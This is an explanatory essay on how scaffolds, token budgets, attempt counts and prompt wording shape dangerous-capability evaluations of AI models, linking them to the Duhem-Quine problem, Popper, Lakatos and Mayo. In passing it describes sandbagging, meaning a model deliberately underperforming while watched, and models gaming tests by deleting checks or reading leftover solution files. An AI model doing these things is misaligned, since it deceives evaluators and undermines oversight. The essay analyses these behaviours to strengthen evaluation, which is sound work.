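# How elicitation choices and other assumptions affect dangerous-capability evaluations

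## What a failed capability test takes for granted

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform tasks that would enable serious harm, such as cyberattacks or automated AI research. Evaluators give the model these tasks, or safer stand-ins for them, and score the outcome. If the model fails, or scores below a level of concern, the result is negative. Negative results are reassuring, but they can be misleading, because a model that can do a task will still fail it if the software around it crashes or the test ends too soon.

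AI developers run many of these tests themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy that relies on them, and *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the procedure these policies share. The developer works out how a model could cause harm, designs proxy tasks for the harmful act, and tries to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer has to act, for example by holding back the release or stopping training until it has dealt with the risk; otherwise, it carries on. Barnett and Thiergart, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out that carrying on depends on an unstated inference that the model is probably safe to deploy because the evaluators could not get it to perform well.

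Outside organisations test models too. METR, a research non-profit, looks for abilities that could speed up AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers its work on publicly available models. METR can see more when it works inside a company, but on the company's terms. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body but not a regulator, also tests models, in some cases before release. According to the trade association techUK (2024), the institute meant its tests as early warnings, not certificates of safety, and developers would still decide whether to release a model.

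### One task from prompt to score

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a small company's web server. She builds such a server on an isolated network, leaves a security flaw in it, and puts a random string of characters in a file that only the administrator can open. Security specialists call this a capture-the-flag task, and the string is the flag. She gives the model the server's address and instructs it to find and submit the flag.

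On its own, the model only reads and writes text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, manages its memory and lets it act in steps. The tools here are a command line and a Python interpreter on a second machine. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. After a few hundred rounds, the record is too long for the model to read at once, so the scaffold replaces the early part with a summary. If the summary leaves out a password the model found in the first ten minutes, the attempt may fail for that reason alone.

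The evaluator also sets a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write during one attempt, counted in word fragments called tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that such caps keep tests affordable and comparable. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost the institute about $10 on average and never more than $60, but a full evaluation needs many tasks and several attempts at each. Our evaluator allows two million tokens per attempt and gives the model five attempts because its output varies between runs. Her scorer is a few lines of code that compare the submitted string with the flag.

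Elicitation is all the work the evaluator does to get the model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists some common techniques: encouraging the model to split a problem into parts, giving it access to the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, or having several copies of the model criticise one another. If the evaluator does this work badly, the model scores lower than it could. Evaluators call this under-elicitation, and the difference between the actual score and the achievable one is the elicitation gap.

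The result comes back as zero out of five.

### Why success and failure differ as evidence

If one of the five attempts had produced the right flag, the evaluator could have concluded that the model found a way to the file, because nobody guesses a long random string. A poor prompt or a small budget would not weaken that conclusion, since the model would have succeeded despite them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make the general point in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but a failure sets no upper bound, because a better scaffold or more training might turn it into a success.

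A success is evidence of a capability only if the model did not bypass the task. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, warns of models that look up benchmark answers online, remove the checks they are failing, or find solution files left in the test environment. A model that reads the flag from a leftover set-up script has shown that it can search a disk, but not that it can break into a server.

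A score of zero out of five is harder to interpret than a success, because different causes can produce the same score. The model may lack the skill, but it may also have found the flaw and run out of tokens one command before reaching the target file, or its tools may have lacked a program that any real attacker would have installed.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Steph Batalis (2026) argued that AI safety evaluations are experiments, and that readers should separate what the experimenter measured from the claims the measurement supports, as they would for any other experiment. Her example is the Western blot, a laboratory method for detecting a particular protein in a sample. If treated cells contain less of the protein than untreated ones, the treatment may have suppressed production, or the cells may be breaking the protein down faster. The blot measures only the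 amount of protein, so a further experiment is needed to show that production fell.

For the invented task, the secure answer to her first question is that five runs of this model, in this scaffold and with two million tokens each, ended without obtaining the flag. The claim that the model cannot break into servers like this one goes beyond that result. Batalis applies the same caution to high scores. Many people who could not name the capital of Laos unprompted could pick it out from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane, and a model's success on a multiple-choice test may similarly depend on being shown the options. She does not mean this as a criticism of evaluations, since a well-run experiment can be informative without settling every question that people bring to it.

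### Five groups of assumptions

The evaluator needs auxiliary assumptions to conclude from the five failed runs that the model lacks the capability. An auxiliary assumption is anything other than the claim under test that must be true for a result to bear on that claim. Hers fall into five groups: the task and scorer work, the tools and scaffold are sufficient, the budget is sufficient, the model is trying, and the task represents the real threat.

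Broken tasks are more common than an outsider might expect. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, audited the production records of a benchmark that gives AI agents command-line tasks. It tests general skill and not dangerous capabilities, but it has the same components as a dangerous-capability evaluation. On 125 of its tasks, no agent had passed honestly. In 14 of these the task author's own reference solution failed, and in 8 more, infrastructure faults caused at least half of the failures. Another 4 could be passed only by getting round the checker, and for 21 the records did not establish that the task was solvable at all. On the remaining 78 tasks the zero seemed to reflect the agents' ability, but for 53 of those the evidence of solvability was a single run of the reference solution. A leaderboard shows the same 0% for two very different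 tasks in the audit: one on which infrastructure faults ended all 18 attempts before any real work began, and a working task that agents failed 33 times, with a median of about 275,000 tokens of output per failed attempt.

Scoring errors and broken tasks can also produce false failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), an audit of five benchmarks, found that 15.3% of the failure verdicts it checked were wrong. About two thirds of these errors came from scorers rejecting acceptable work, and the rest came from broken tasks. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which collects tasks from many benchmarks, reviewers found an audio test that had lost its audio during conversion. Agents received only a transcript but lost marks for misjudging the speakers' emotions.

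A capable model can fail a working task because its scaffold is poor. In a classic example from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, on the security benchmark CyberSecEval 2. Google's Project Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold. Barnett and Thiergart report in their second paper that it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts, so the 5% had greatly understated what the model could do. The way a provider runs a model can also lower its performance. Compression or a misconfigured template can degrade the model without any visible error, which is why the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores.

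Treating a failed test as evidence that a model lacks a capability also assumes that its token budget was large enough. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual practice of allowing a modest token budget and a single submission to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. One of AISI's tests, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model the institute tested finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so all of them would have failed with our evaluator's budget of two million.

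A low token cap can serve a good purpose. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* used a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task to compare models over time, and stated that this understates what they can do. It would be a mistake to read such a score as the upper limit of a model's capability.

The number of attempts is also part of the budget. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model with a 5% chance per attempt will fail all five of an evaluator's attempts about 77% of the time, but it will succeed at least once in an attacker's fifty attempts about 92% of the time. Five failures therefore don't rule out that a patient attacker could use the model.

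One assumption is that the model is trying, meaning that its performance reflects its ability. Safety training can break that assumption. A model asked to break into a server may recognise the task as an attack and refuse, which is easy to spot in the transcript. It may also run two scans, report that the server looks secure and stop, which looks much more like incompetence. A score of zero caused by refusals is evidence about the model's safeguards, which an attacker may find a way round. For this reason, Barnett and Thiergart suggest in *Declare and Justify* that evaluators may need versions of the model without safety training. A more troubling possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability during a test. A model that did this well would leave a transcript of plausible failed attempts. The absence of any mention of the test would prove little, since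 a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

Finally, a test can work as designed and still be a poor proxy for the threat. Failure at a proxy task is reassuring only if the harmful act requires that task. In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The model failed to complete it, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* cautions against concluding that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the sections that involve ordinary office IT. Attackers who already had a foothold in the industrial network would not need to get through those sections. AISI reported that a later version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, but because the model had changed,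 this result does not show how the earlier version would have done on the industrial part alone.

If an evaluator is 90% sure of each of the five groups, and the five are independent, she can be only 59% sure that all of them hold. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, makes a similar calculation for performance. If each of nine features of a test set-up delivers 90% of what the best available choice would, and the losses multiply, the test captures 39% of the model's capability. Treating the factors as independent is a simplification in both calculations. For instance, a strong model may make up for a weak scaffold, which would reduce the loss.

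### Adjustments can err both ways

An evaluator who dislikes a result can always find an assumption to blame, because the test rests on so many. Suppose she is convinced that the model is dangerous. When it scores zero out of five, she blames the token budget and raises it to 50 million. The model fails again, so she blames the scaffold and has it rewritten. When the model fails once more, she decides that it must be sandbagging. Any one of these explanations might be true. But if she turns to a new explanation whenever the previous one fails, no test result could count against her belief.

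Now suppose that she works for a developer with a release date to meet and is convinced that the model is safe. On the third attempt the model captures the flag. She objects that the flaw resembled a published one, so the model was only remembering, that the server had no defenders, and that no real criminal would spend so many tokens. These points can be fair too. AISI's own ranges lack active defenders and carry no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI concluded that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. AISI was limiting how far its results extend, whereas our evaluator uses the missing defenders to dismiss the success altogether, even though the model did break into the server.

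Elicitation can also push a score too high. An evaluator who rewrites her prompt twenty times against the same five servers and keeps the best-scoring version may end up with a prompt full of hints about those servers. The hints raise the score without making the model any better at breaking into other systems.

Whether it is reasonable to blame an assumption depends on the evidence against it besides the unwelcome result. The evaluator can often get this evidence directly. They can check the logs to see whether the five runs hit the token limit, and a security specialist with the same tools can test the server to find out whether the flaw is there.

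## When a failed prediction may be blamed on an assumption

When an evaluator's prediction fails, at least one of the claims behind it is false, but the failure doesn't show which one. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem. It makes it hard to tell whether blaming an assumption is reasonable or just an excuse.

### Duhem and Quine

*Physical Theory and Experiment*, part of a 1906 book by the French physicist Pierre Duhem, gives an example from optics. Franz Neumann had assumed that the vibration in a ray of polarised light runs parallel to the ray's plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener predicted that, if so, a beam of light and its reflection from a glass plate would together produce a certain pattern of dark and light bands. His experiment showed no such bands, and he concluded that Neumann was wrong. But to make the prediction, Wiener had also assumed that the intensity of light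 depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that one could accept Wiener's result and keep Neumann's assumption by measuring intensity by potential energy instead.

Duhem compared the physicist with a doctor, who can't dissect a patient the way a watchmaker takes apart a stopped watch and examines each wheel until he finds the broken one. The doctor has to infer the illness from symptoms that affect the whole body.

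The evaluator's case has the same logical form. Let C be the claim that the model can break into a small company's server, and let A₁ to A₅ be her five groups of assumptions (about the task, the tools, the budget, the model's effort and the threat). Together they predict success, S:

(C and A₁ and A₂ and A₃ and A₄ and A₅) → S

The six claims can be true or false in 64 combinations, and the failure she observed rules out only the one in which all six are true. In 31 of the remaining 63, C is true, meaning the model is capable. These are counts, not probabilities, and a capable model may still fail a good test by bad luck. But the counts show how little she can deduce from the failure without other evidence.

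Unlike Duhem's physicist, our evaluator can check some parts of her test separately. She can submit the flag by hand to see whether the scorer accepts it, and have a specialist try the server. But she can't test the model apart from its scaffold, so she has to infer which of the two is at fault from how they perform together.

W. V. O. Quine went further than Duhem, who wrote about physics. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), Quine argued that our statements about the world face experience "only as a corporate body", and that experience might lead us to revise even logic. He concluded that "any statement can be held true come what may" if we change enough of our other beliefs or, as a last resort, plead hallucination. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, warned against attributing this view to Duhem, who denied that an experiment can refute an isolated hypothesis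 but did not claim that people can always save any hypothesis.

Duhem and Quine both thought that some ways of removing a contradiction were better than others. Quine observed that we tend to disturb our other beliefs as little as possible. If we walk down Elm Street and see no brick houses, we give up the belief that there are brick houses there rather than revise our physics. Duhem appealed to what he called good sense. His example was Jean-Baptiste Biot, who defended the theory that light consists of particles by adding one correction after another. The theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. When Foucault found the opposite, Biot stopped defending the theory, although he could have continued without contradicting himself.

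Duhem admitted that good sense is a vague standard. He also warned that passions and interests distort it, especially the vanity that makes a physicist too lenient towards his own system and too harsh towards other people's. An evaluator whose employer wants to release the model next week has such an interest, so she needs a rule that a colleague could check.

### Popper's rule and ad hoc adjustments

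Karl Popper proposed such a rule in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of a book first published in German in 1934. He conceded that a determined theorist can always escape a bad result, and listed the main ways to do so: add a hypothesis, change a definition, doubt the experimenter, or doubt the competence of whoever derived the prediction. Logic does not forbid these moves, so scientists have to decide not to rely on them. Under Popper's rule, scientists should accept an added hypothesis only if it makes the theory more testable, meaning that the theory rules out more than it did before.

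One of Popper's examples of a good addition was Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, which forbids two electrons in an atom from sharing a state. His example of a bad one was FitzGerald and Lorentz's hypothesis that moving bodies contract. Michelson and Morley had looked for an effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light and found none, and a contraction of just the right size would explain why. Popper objected that the hypothesis only restored agreement with the experiment, whereas relativity predicted new effects that physicists could look for.

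An adjustment is ad hoc if someone makes it after seeing a result, it saves a favoured conclusion, and it has no evidence beyond the result it explains away. Making a change after the result is not a fault in itself, because people rarely notice a faulty assumption before a prediction fails. Popper's rule is relevant because only a testable change can gain independent evidence later.

Popper made an exception for small mishaps. A scientist may attribute a single unrepeatable measurement to error without proposing a new theory to explain it. If the power failed during one of the five runs, the evaluator can discard that run. But if she blames all five on faults in the machine, she is making a claim about her equipment that she can test by running the task on another machine.

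He was stricter about definitions. Scientists may change them, but only openly, and they must then examine the altered theory as if it were new. Suppose the model captures the flag, and the evaluator then decides that breaking into a server should mean breaking into one with active defenders. That definition may be better, but it changes the claim she set out to test, and her five runs against an undefended server provide little evidence for or against the new claim.

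### Neptune and Vulcan

*The Duhem-Quine thesis and the dark matter problem* (Reynolds, 2018) compares two famous cases in which astronomers blamed a failed prediction on an unknown planet. After Uranus was discovered in 1781, its observed positions did not match those astronomers calculated from Newton's law of gravitation. Some suspected that gravity worked differently so far from the sun, and others that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. In the 1820s Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel had a third idea, that gravitational attraction depends on a body's chemical composition, but he dropped it after testing pendulums made of different substances and finding no effect. In 1846 astronomers found the unknown planet, Neptune, close to where calculations had placed it.

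Mercury's orbit also departed from prediction. Its closest point to the sun moves 43 arc seconds per century (about a hundredth of a degree) more than the pull of the other planets can explain. Urbain Le Verrier, who had calculated where to look for Neptune, again proposed an unseen planet, named Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the extra movement by replacing Newton's law.

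Both planets satisfied Popper's rule when astronomers first proposed them, because both gave observers something to look for. Vulcan was a reasonable hypothesis that turned out to be wrong. It would have become an ad hoc adjustment if its supporters had claimed, after every failed search, that it was smaller and darker than they had thought. Similarly, an evaluator can reasonably blame an assumption, even if it later proves sound, as long as she tests that explanation and accepts the result.

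The philosopher Imre Lakatos drew another lesson from Mercury in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), where he distinguished refuting a theory from rejecting it. Mercury's orbit may have refuted Newton's theory of gravity, but scientists rejected the theory only once they had Einstein's to replace it. Lakatos therefore judged a series of changes to a theory as a whole. The series is progressive if each change predicts some new fact and at least some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away one bad result after another. Proposing Neptune was progressive by this standard. Proposing Vulcan also led to a new prediction, but that prediction failed.

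Lakatos also pointed out that the target of a test depends on what the experimenter takes for granted. If a radio telescope finds planets where the accepted theory of gravity does not allow them, the readings refute that theory only if astronomers trust their theory of radio signals. If they trust the theory of gravity instead, the same readings refute their theory of radio signals. Evaluators can use the same reasoning. A failed run in a trusted scaffold is evidence about the model, but if they already know that the model can do the task, as in a positive control, the failure is evidence about the scaffold.

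### "A better scaffold would succeed"

After the score of zero out of five, a colleague tells the evaluator that the model would succeed with a better scaffold. He may well be right, since Project Naptime's new scaffold made that difference to GPT-4 Turbo. But no result could count against his claim as stated, because however many scaffolds fail, someone could always write another.

The claim becomes testable once he says what is wrong with the current scaffold. Suppose the logs show that in four of the five runs the model found a password early on, and the scaffold's summary then left it out. The evaluator can now predict that if the scaffold keeps passwords, the model will capture the flag in some of the next ten runs. She can also predict that scores will not change on tasks short enough to need no summary. Since losing a password would hurt on any long task, the fix should also help on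 servers she did not use while working on the scaffold.

If these predictions come true, the complaint about the scaffold is supported by more than the zero score it was meant to explain. If the model keeps its password and still fails, the complaint no longer explains the failure, and everyone involved should become more confident that the model lacks the skill. The colleague can name another fault, but if he reaches a fourth and none of the repairs has raised any score, his defence begins to look ad hoc. METR has tried to make such judgements more consistent by sorting failures according to whether a developer could easily fix the cause.

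A more specific prediction is a stronger test. Nearly any model does a little better with more tokens, so predicting only that the model will improve is a weak test. Predicting that another 200,000 tokens will be enough, because the model was one command away from the file in run three, is much riskier and therefore more informative if it comes true.

### "That success was memorised"

The opposite excuse is that a successful model had merely memorised a published attack. This protects a belief that the model is safe, but it is sometimes true, and it can be tested. A model that is reciting should go to the right attack almost at once, without exploring the server. It should fail if the evaluator alters the flaw so that the published steps no longer work. It should also do worse on flaws that became public after its training data ends. If the model explores for an hour, tries several wrong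 approaches and then breaks into the altered server too, whoever proposed this explanation should withdraw it.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, suggest a related technique for question-and-answer benchmarks. They avoid the problem of leaked test questions by rewording them into versions the model has presumably not seen in training. Our evaluator, however, has to alter the server, because a model that knows the published attack will still know it if only the instructions change.

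Claiming that a success was memorised implies that a system without the capability could have passed. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) holds that any benchmark fails if a system without the mechanism in question can satisfy it. The evaluator could test for this by running a simple script that tries every published attack in turn. If the script captures the flag, her task did not require much skill.

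However, Kalaitzidis's condition is stricter than dangerous-capability evaluations need. He is concerned with concepts such as autonomous learning, where it matters how the system gets its result. It makes no difference to the owner of a real server with the published flaw whether the attacker's model reasoned its way in or remembered the steps. If many such servers exist, a memorised attack is a dangerous capability. The success therefore still counts despite the objection, but it is no longer evidence that the model can find new flaws.

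### How far one failure should move belief

In practice an evaluator has degrees of confidence in the assumptions, which this section has so far treated as either true or false. In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling proposed using probabilities to address Duhem's problem. He assigned probabilities to the theory and the auxiliary assumption before the prediction failed, then used Bayes' theorem to update both. He wanted to explain how scientists could reasonably keep a central theory after such a failure and drop the assumption instead.

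The following numbers are invented to illustrate the method. Before the test, the evaluator gives the model a 0.5 chance of being capable. She gives her elicitation a 0.8 chance of being adequate, whether or not the model is capable. A capable model fails the whole test with probability 0.1 if the elicitation is adequate and 0.9 if it is not. An incapable model always fails.

| Model and elicitation | Probability before the test | Chance of failing | Product | Probability after a failure |
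|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, adequate | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.063 |
| Capable, inadequate | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.143 |
| Incapable, adequate | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.635 |
| Incapable, inadequate | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.159 |

The products add up to 0.63, the overall probability of a failure, and dividing each product by 0.63 gives the last column. The probability that the model is capable falls from 0.5 to about 0.21, and the probability that the elicitation was adequate falls from 0.8 to about 0.70, so the failure counts against both claims, but mostly against the claim that the model is capable.

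If the evaluator had given her elicitation only a 0.4 chance of being adequate, the same failure would have lowered the probability that the model was capable only to about 0.37, because a capable model would probably have failed such a test anyway.

Checking a doubtful assumption can be more informative than repeating the test. If she repeats the whole test with the same scaffold and the model fails again, the probability that it has the capability falls from 0.21 to about 0.15 in the first case, but only from 0.37 to 0.33 in the second, because any fault in the elicitation is still there. If she instead investigates the elicitation and finds that it was adequate, the probability falls to 0.09 in both cases. If she finds that it was inadequate, the probability rises to 0.47, almost where it started, because her test provided almost no evidence about the capability.

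The philosopher Deborah Mayo objected in 1997 that this method shows what a person's beliefs lead them to blame, but not whether the blame is deserved. The example supports her objection. An evaluator who starts out 90% sure that the model is capable will still be 70% sure after the failure, and her confidence in the elicitation will drop from 0.8 to about 0.46. A colleague who starts at 10% will end at about 3% and remain confident in the elicitation. Both have calculated correctly. Their estimates will move closer together as results accumulate, but only if they agree on how likely a capable model was to fail, which is usually the point in dispute.

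Dorling's method is still useful because it requires people to state these probabilities. Someone who dismisses a negative result has to say how poor they think the elicitation was, and a colleague can then ask for the evidence.

### Whether the test would have found it

Mayo's own approach is to assess the test instead of the tester's beliefs. A result supports a claim only if the test was severe, meaning it would very probably have given a different result if the claim were false. A model's failure on a test therefore supports the claim that the model lacks a capability only if the test would probably have found the capability had it been there.

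Physicists reason this way about particles they fail to find. *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (Mättig and Stöltzner, 2018) describes the search for the Higgs boson, a particle predicted in the 1960s. The Large Electron-Positron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory, began taking data in 1989 and ended without a significant sign of it. The collider was sensitive enough that it should have revealed a Higgs boson with a mass of 114.4 GeV or less (GeV is a unit of particle mass). Physicists therefore concluded that the particle, if it existed, had to be heavier, not that it did not exist. A later collider found it at about 125 GeV.

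Evaluators can calculate part of this limit for their own tests. If everything in the evaluator's set-up works and the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 45% of attempts would fail five times in a row only about 5% of the time. Her zero successes in five attempts are therefore strong evidence against a success rate of 45% or more. They are weak evidence against a rate of 5%, because she would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at that rate. Her result is good evidence that the model doesn't do the task reliably, but almost no evidence that it can't do it.

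That arithmetic accounts only for bad luck. If the scaffold drops the password every time, 59 attempts are no better than five. In the worked example, the test had a 74% chance of catching a capable model when the elicitation had a 0.8 probability of being adequate, and a 42% chance when that probability was 0.4. Mayo would require evaluators to probe the set-up for ways it could hide a capability, rather than base such probabilities on their own confidence alone.

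As Mättig and Stöltzner explain, the theory predicted, for each possible mass of the Higgs boson, how colliders would produce it and what traces it would leave. Physicists could therefore work out what their detectors should have recorded. Evaluators have no comparable theory to predict how a model that can break into servers behaves when its scaffold is mediocre.

### Scores as inferences from a theory

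Jo and Wilson, both of MIT, argue that evaluators rely on a theory of capability all the same, usually without stating it. To read a benchmark score as a measure of ability is to assume something about how ability shows itself in a test. They trace the usual assumption to classical test theory, which psychologists developed in the early 20th century for testing people. It treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus an error ε:

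φ = θ + ε

The error is random, averages out to zero, and is unrelated to the true score. This is a fair description of someone who is tired one day and lucky the next, and with enough questions the average score comes close to the true one.

Language models also make errors of another kind. Their accuracy can depend on how a question is worded, even when the meaning stays the same, and the effect does not go away when the evaluator asks again in the same words. Jo and Wilson add a term for it, where x is the wording:

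φ = θ + s(x) + ε

They then prove that a benchmark whose wordings are not independent of one another cannot separate θ from s, because adding any number to θ and subtracting it from s leaves the expected scores unchanged. The data determine only the sum of the two. For example, a model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time may have a true accuracy of 70% and an unlucky wording, or a true accuracy of 50% and a lucky one. This is a mathematical form of Duhem's problem, and more data of the same kind will not solve it.

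Their solution is to ask each question in many wordings and average the scores. They tried this on seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 20 wordings of each question in eight tasks from two existing benchmarks. In one task, for example, the model has to say which of two words has more letters or, in a reworded version, which is longer. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task, the score on the original wording differed systematically from the average over the rewordings, by as much as 15 percentage points. On a rhyming task, the original wording lowered the score of one Llama model but raised the scores of a Qwen and a Gemma model. On a task about judging causes, smaller Qwen and Gemma models scored higher than larger ones from the same families on the original wording, but lower after averaging.

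Jo and Wilson also tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which were less sensitive to wording. On a task about recommending films, the difference was at most 8 points. All these models are now old, and the tasks have short answers, so the 15-point difference doesn't show how much wording matters when a current model works on a server for hours and has many chances to recover from an awkward instruction.

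Jo and Wilson's reasoning carries over better than their numbers. A fuller version of their equation has further terms for sampling settings and for context, such as the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the task), but they did not test those terms. Scaffolds and token budgets would need terms of their own, and for these, averaging is a poor remedy. Averaging works for wording only if the effects of natural wordings cancel out, which is an auxiliary assumption. A token budget that is too small understates a model's ability, and no other budget overstates it, so the errors do not cancel.

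Another problem is that Jo and Wilson's true score, an average over wordings, estimates how well a model serves a typical user. An attacker who finds one wording that works will keep using it, so for a dangerous capability the best wording matters more than the average one, and the true score can understate what the attacker would get. Their advice to report how much a score varies, along with the score itself, helps because readers can see from a wide spread that some wordings do far better than the average.

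A second method estimates ability from fewer questions by choosing the most informative ones. It needed only 4% to 27% of the questions to reach similar precision. But it makes more assumptions, including that the evaluator already knows how difficult each question is. If the results look wrong, that assumption could also be the cause.

### Where the theory runs out

Popper's rule specifies what kind of explanation the evaluator should offer, but *Falsification and refutation* points out that a critic can challenge each new auxiliary hypothesis in the same way as the last. For example, if the logs show that no run hit the token limit, a critic can doubt the logs. People eventually stop because the next check is easy and finds no problem, or because nobody present seriously doubts the answer. Popper's account relied on simple statements of observation that scientists accept for the time being.

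The rules also don't say how long to keep blaming an assumption before giving up the hypothesis. Astronomers needed decades to explain the orbit of Uranus, and those who kept Newton's theory were right, but those who kept it when Mercury's orbit didn't fit were wrong. For many years, nobody could have told the two cases apart by their logic. Duhem thought that no strict rule could say when to give up. Astronomers could wait, but an evaluator may have only two weeks, and giving up the search for a capability too early could expose other people to harm.

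In the worked example, the result was fairly reassuring if the elicitation had a 0.8 chance of being adequate, but weak if the chance was 0.4. No principle about testability can supply that probability, because it depends on the particular model and scaffold. To estimate it, evaluators have to vary the budget, tools or prompt and measure how much the score changes.

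## Experiments that vary token budgets, attempts and feedback

The simplest way to find out whether a token budget was too small is to raise it and see if the score changes. McFadyen and colleagues, of AISI, did this with 12 models and seven benchmarks. They allowed between 5 and 100 million tokens per attempt, compared with the two million our evaluator allowed. They also tested the effect of letting a model submit several answers and telling it whether each one is right.

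### The design

In the main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues tested three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks of mathematics, software engineering, medicine and expert knowledge. None of these benchmarks tests a dangerous capability, so they also reused AISI's earlier results on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, attempted by ten models, and on The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a corporate network, attempted by five.

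Every model in the main experiment used the same basic scaffold, which began to summarise a run's record once the record passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and after each one the scaffold prompted it to refine the answer or try a different approach. In half of the runs, the scaffold confirmed only that the answer had been saved. In the other half, it reported whether the answer was correct, and a correct answer ended the run. Each model ran five times per task under each feedback condition. AISI had collected the cyber results under similar rules but always with feedback, so those results can't show how much the feedback contributed.

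McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple and did not tune the prompts or tools to any benchmark, so they regard their gains as a conservative estimate of what extra computation can achieve.

### Success as a function of tokens

The results take the form of a curve instead of a single score. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens that run *i* had used when it first produced a correct answer. The run counts as a failure at any budget *t* below κᵢ and as a success from there on:

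Sᵢ(t) = 1 if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

A run that never succeeds stays at 0. The average over all *N* runs is the cumulative success curve:

S(t) = (S₁(t) + S₂(t) + … + S_N(t)) / N

Suppose our evaluator builds ten servers and gives her model five runs at each, with a cap of 50 million tokens per run. Of the 50 runs, 5 capture the flag within 2 million tokens, 20 within 25 million and 22 within 50 million. Her curve therefore passes through 10%, 40% and 44% at those budgets, and with her old cap she would have reported only the 10%.

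If a run reaches the cap without capturing the flag, the evaluator knows only that success would have taken more than 50 million tokens, if it came at all. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored, as when a patient is still alive at the end of a medical study. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents and treats the time to success as unobserved when the budget stops a run early, whereas a plain pass rate counts that run the same as any other failure.

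To measure whether a curve is still rising at the cap, McFadyen and colleagues compare the success rate *y* there with the rate at half the cap:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Dividing by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, converts the gain from one doubling of tokens into a gain per tenfold increase. For our evaluator, g = (44 − 40) / 0.301, or about 13 percentage points per tenfold increase. When g is below 1 point, McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak and say the curve has reached a plateau.

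Models can clear this threshold easily. A gain of one point per tenfold increase in tokens is only 0.3 points between half the cap and the cap. Each model made 355 runs on the capture-the-flag tasks, so two runs that first succeeded in the second half of the budget were enough to meet it. A model "still improving" by this measure may be improving very slowly. The measure also describes the curve only up to the cap, so our evaluator can't conclude that 500 million tokens would add another 13 points.

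### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared the success rate on the five main benchmarks at their own cap with the rate at the budget evaluators typically use. Where practice varies, they used the upper end of the range. The gains are averages over the six models, with and without feedback.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
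| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

McFadyen and colleagues do not say what the ± figures measure, but on the first two benchmarks they are almost as large as the gains, so 12 points is not a reliable prediction of how much a given model will gain. The FrontierMath result is especially fragile because it comes from only 12 tasks, each worth more than 8 points.

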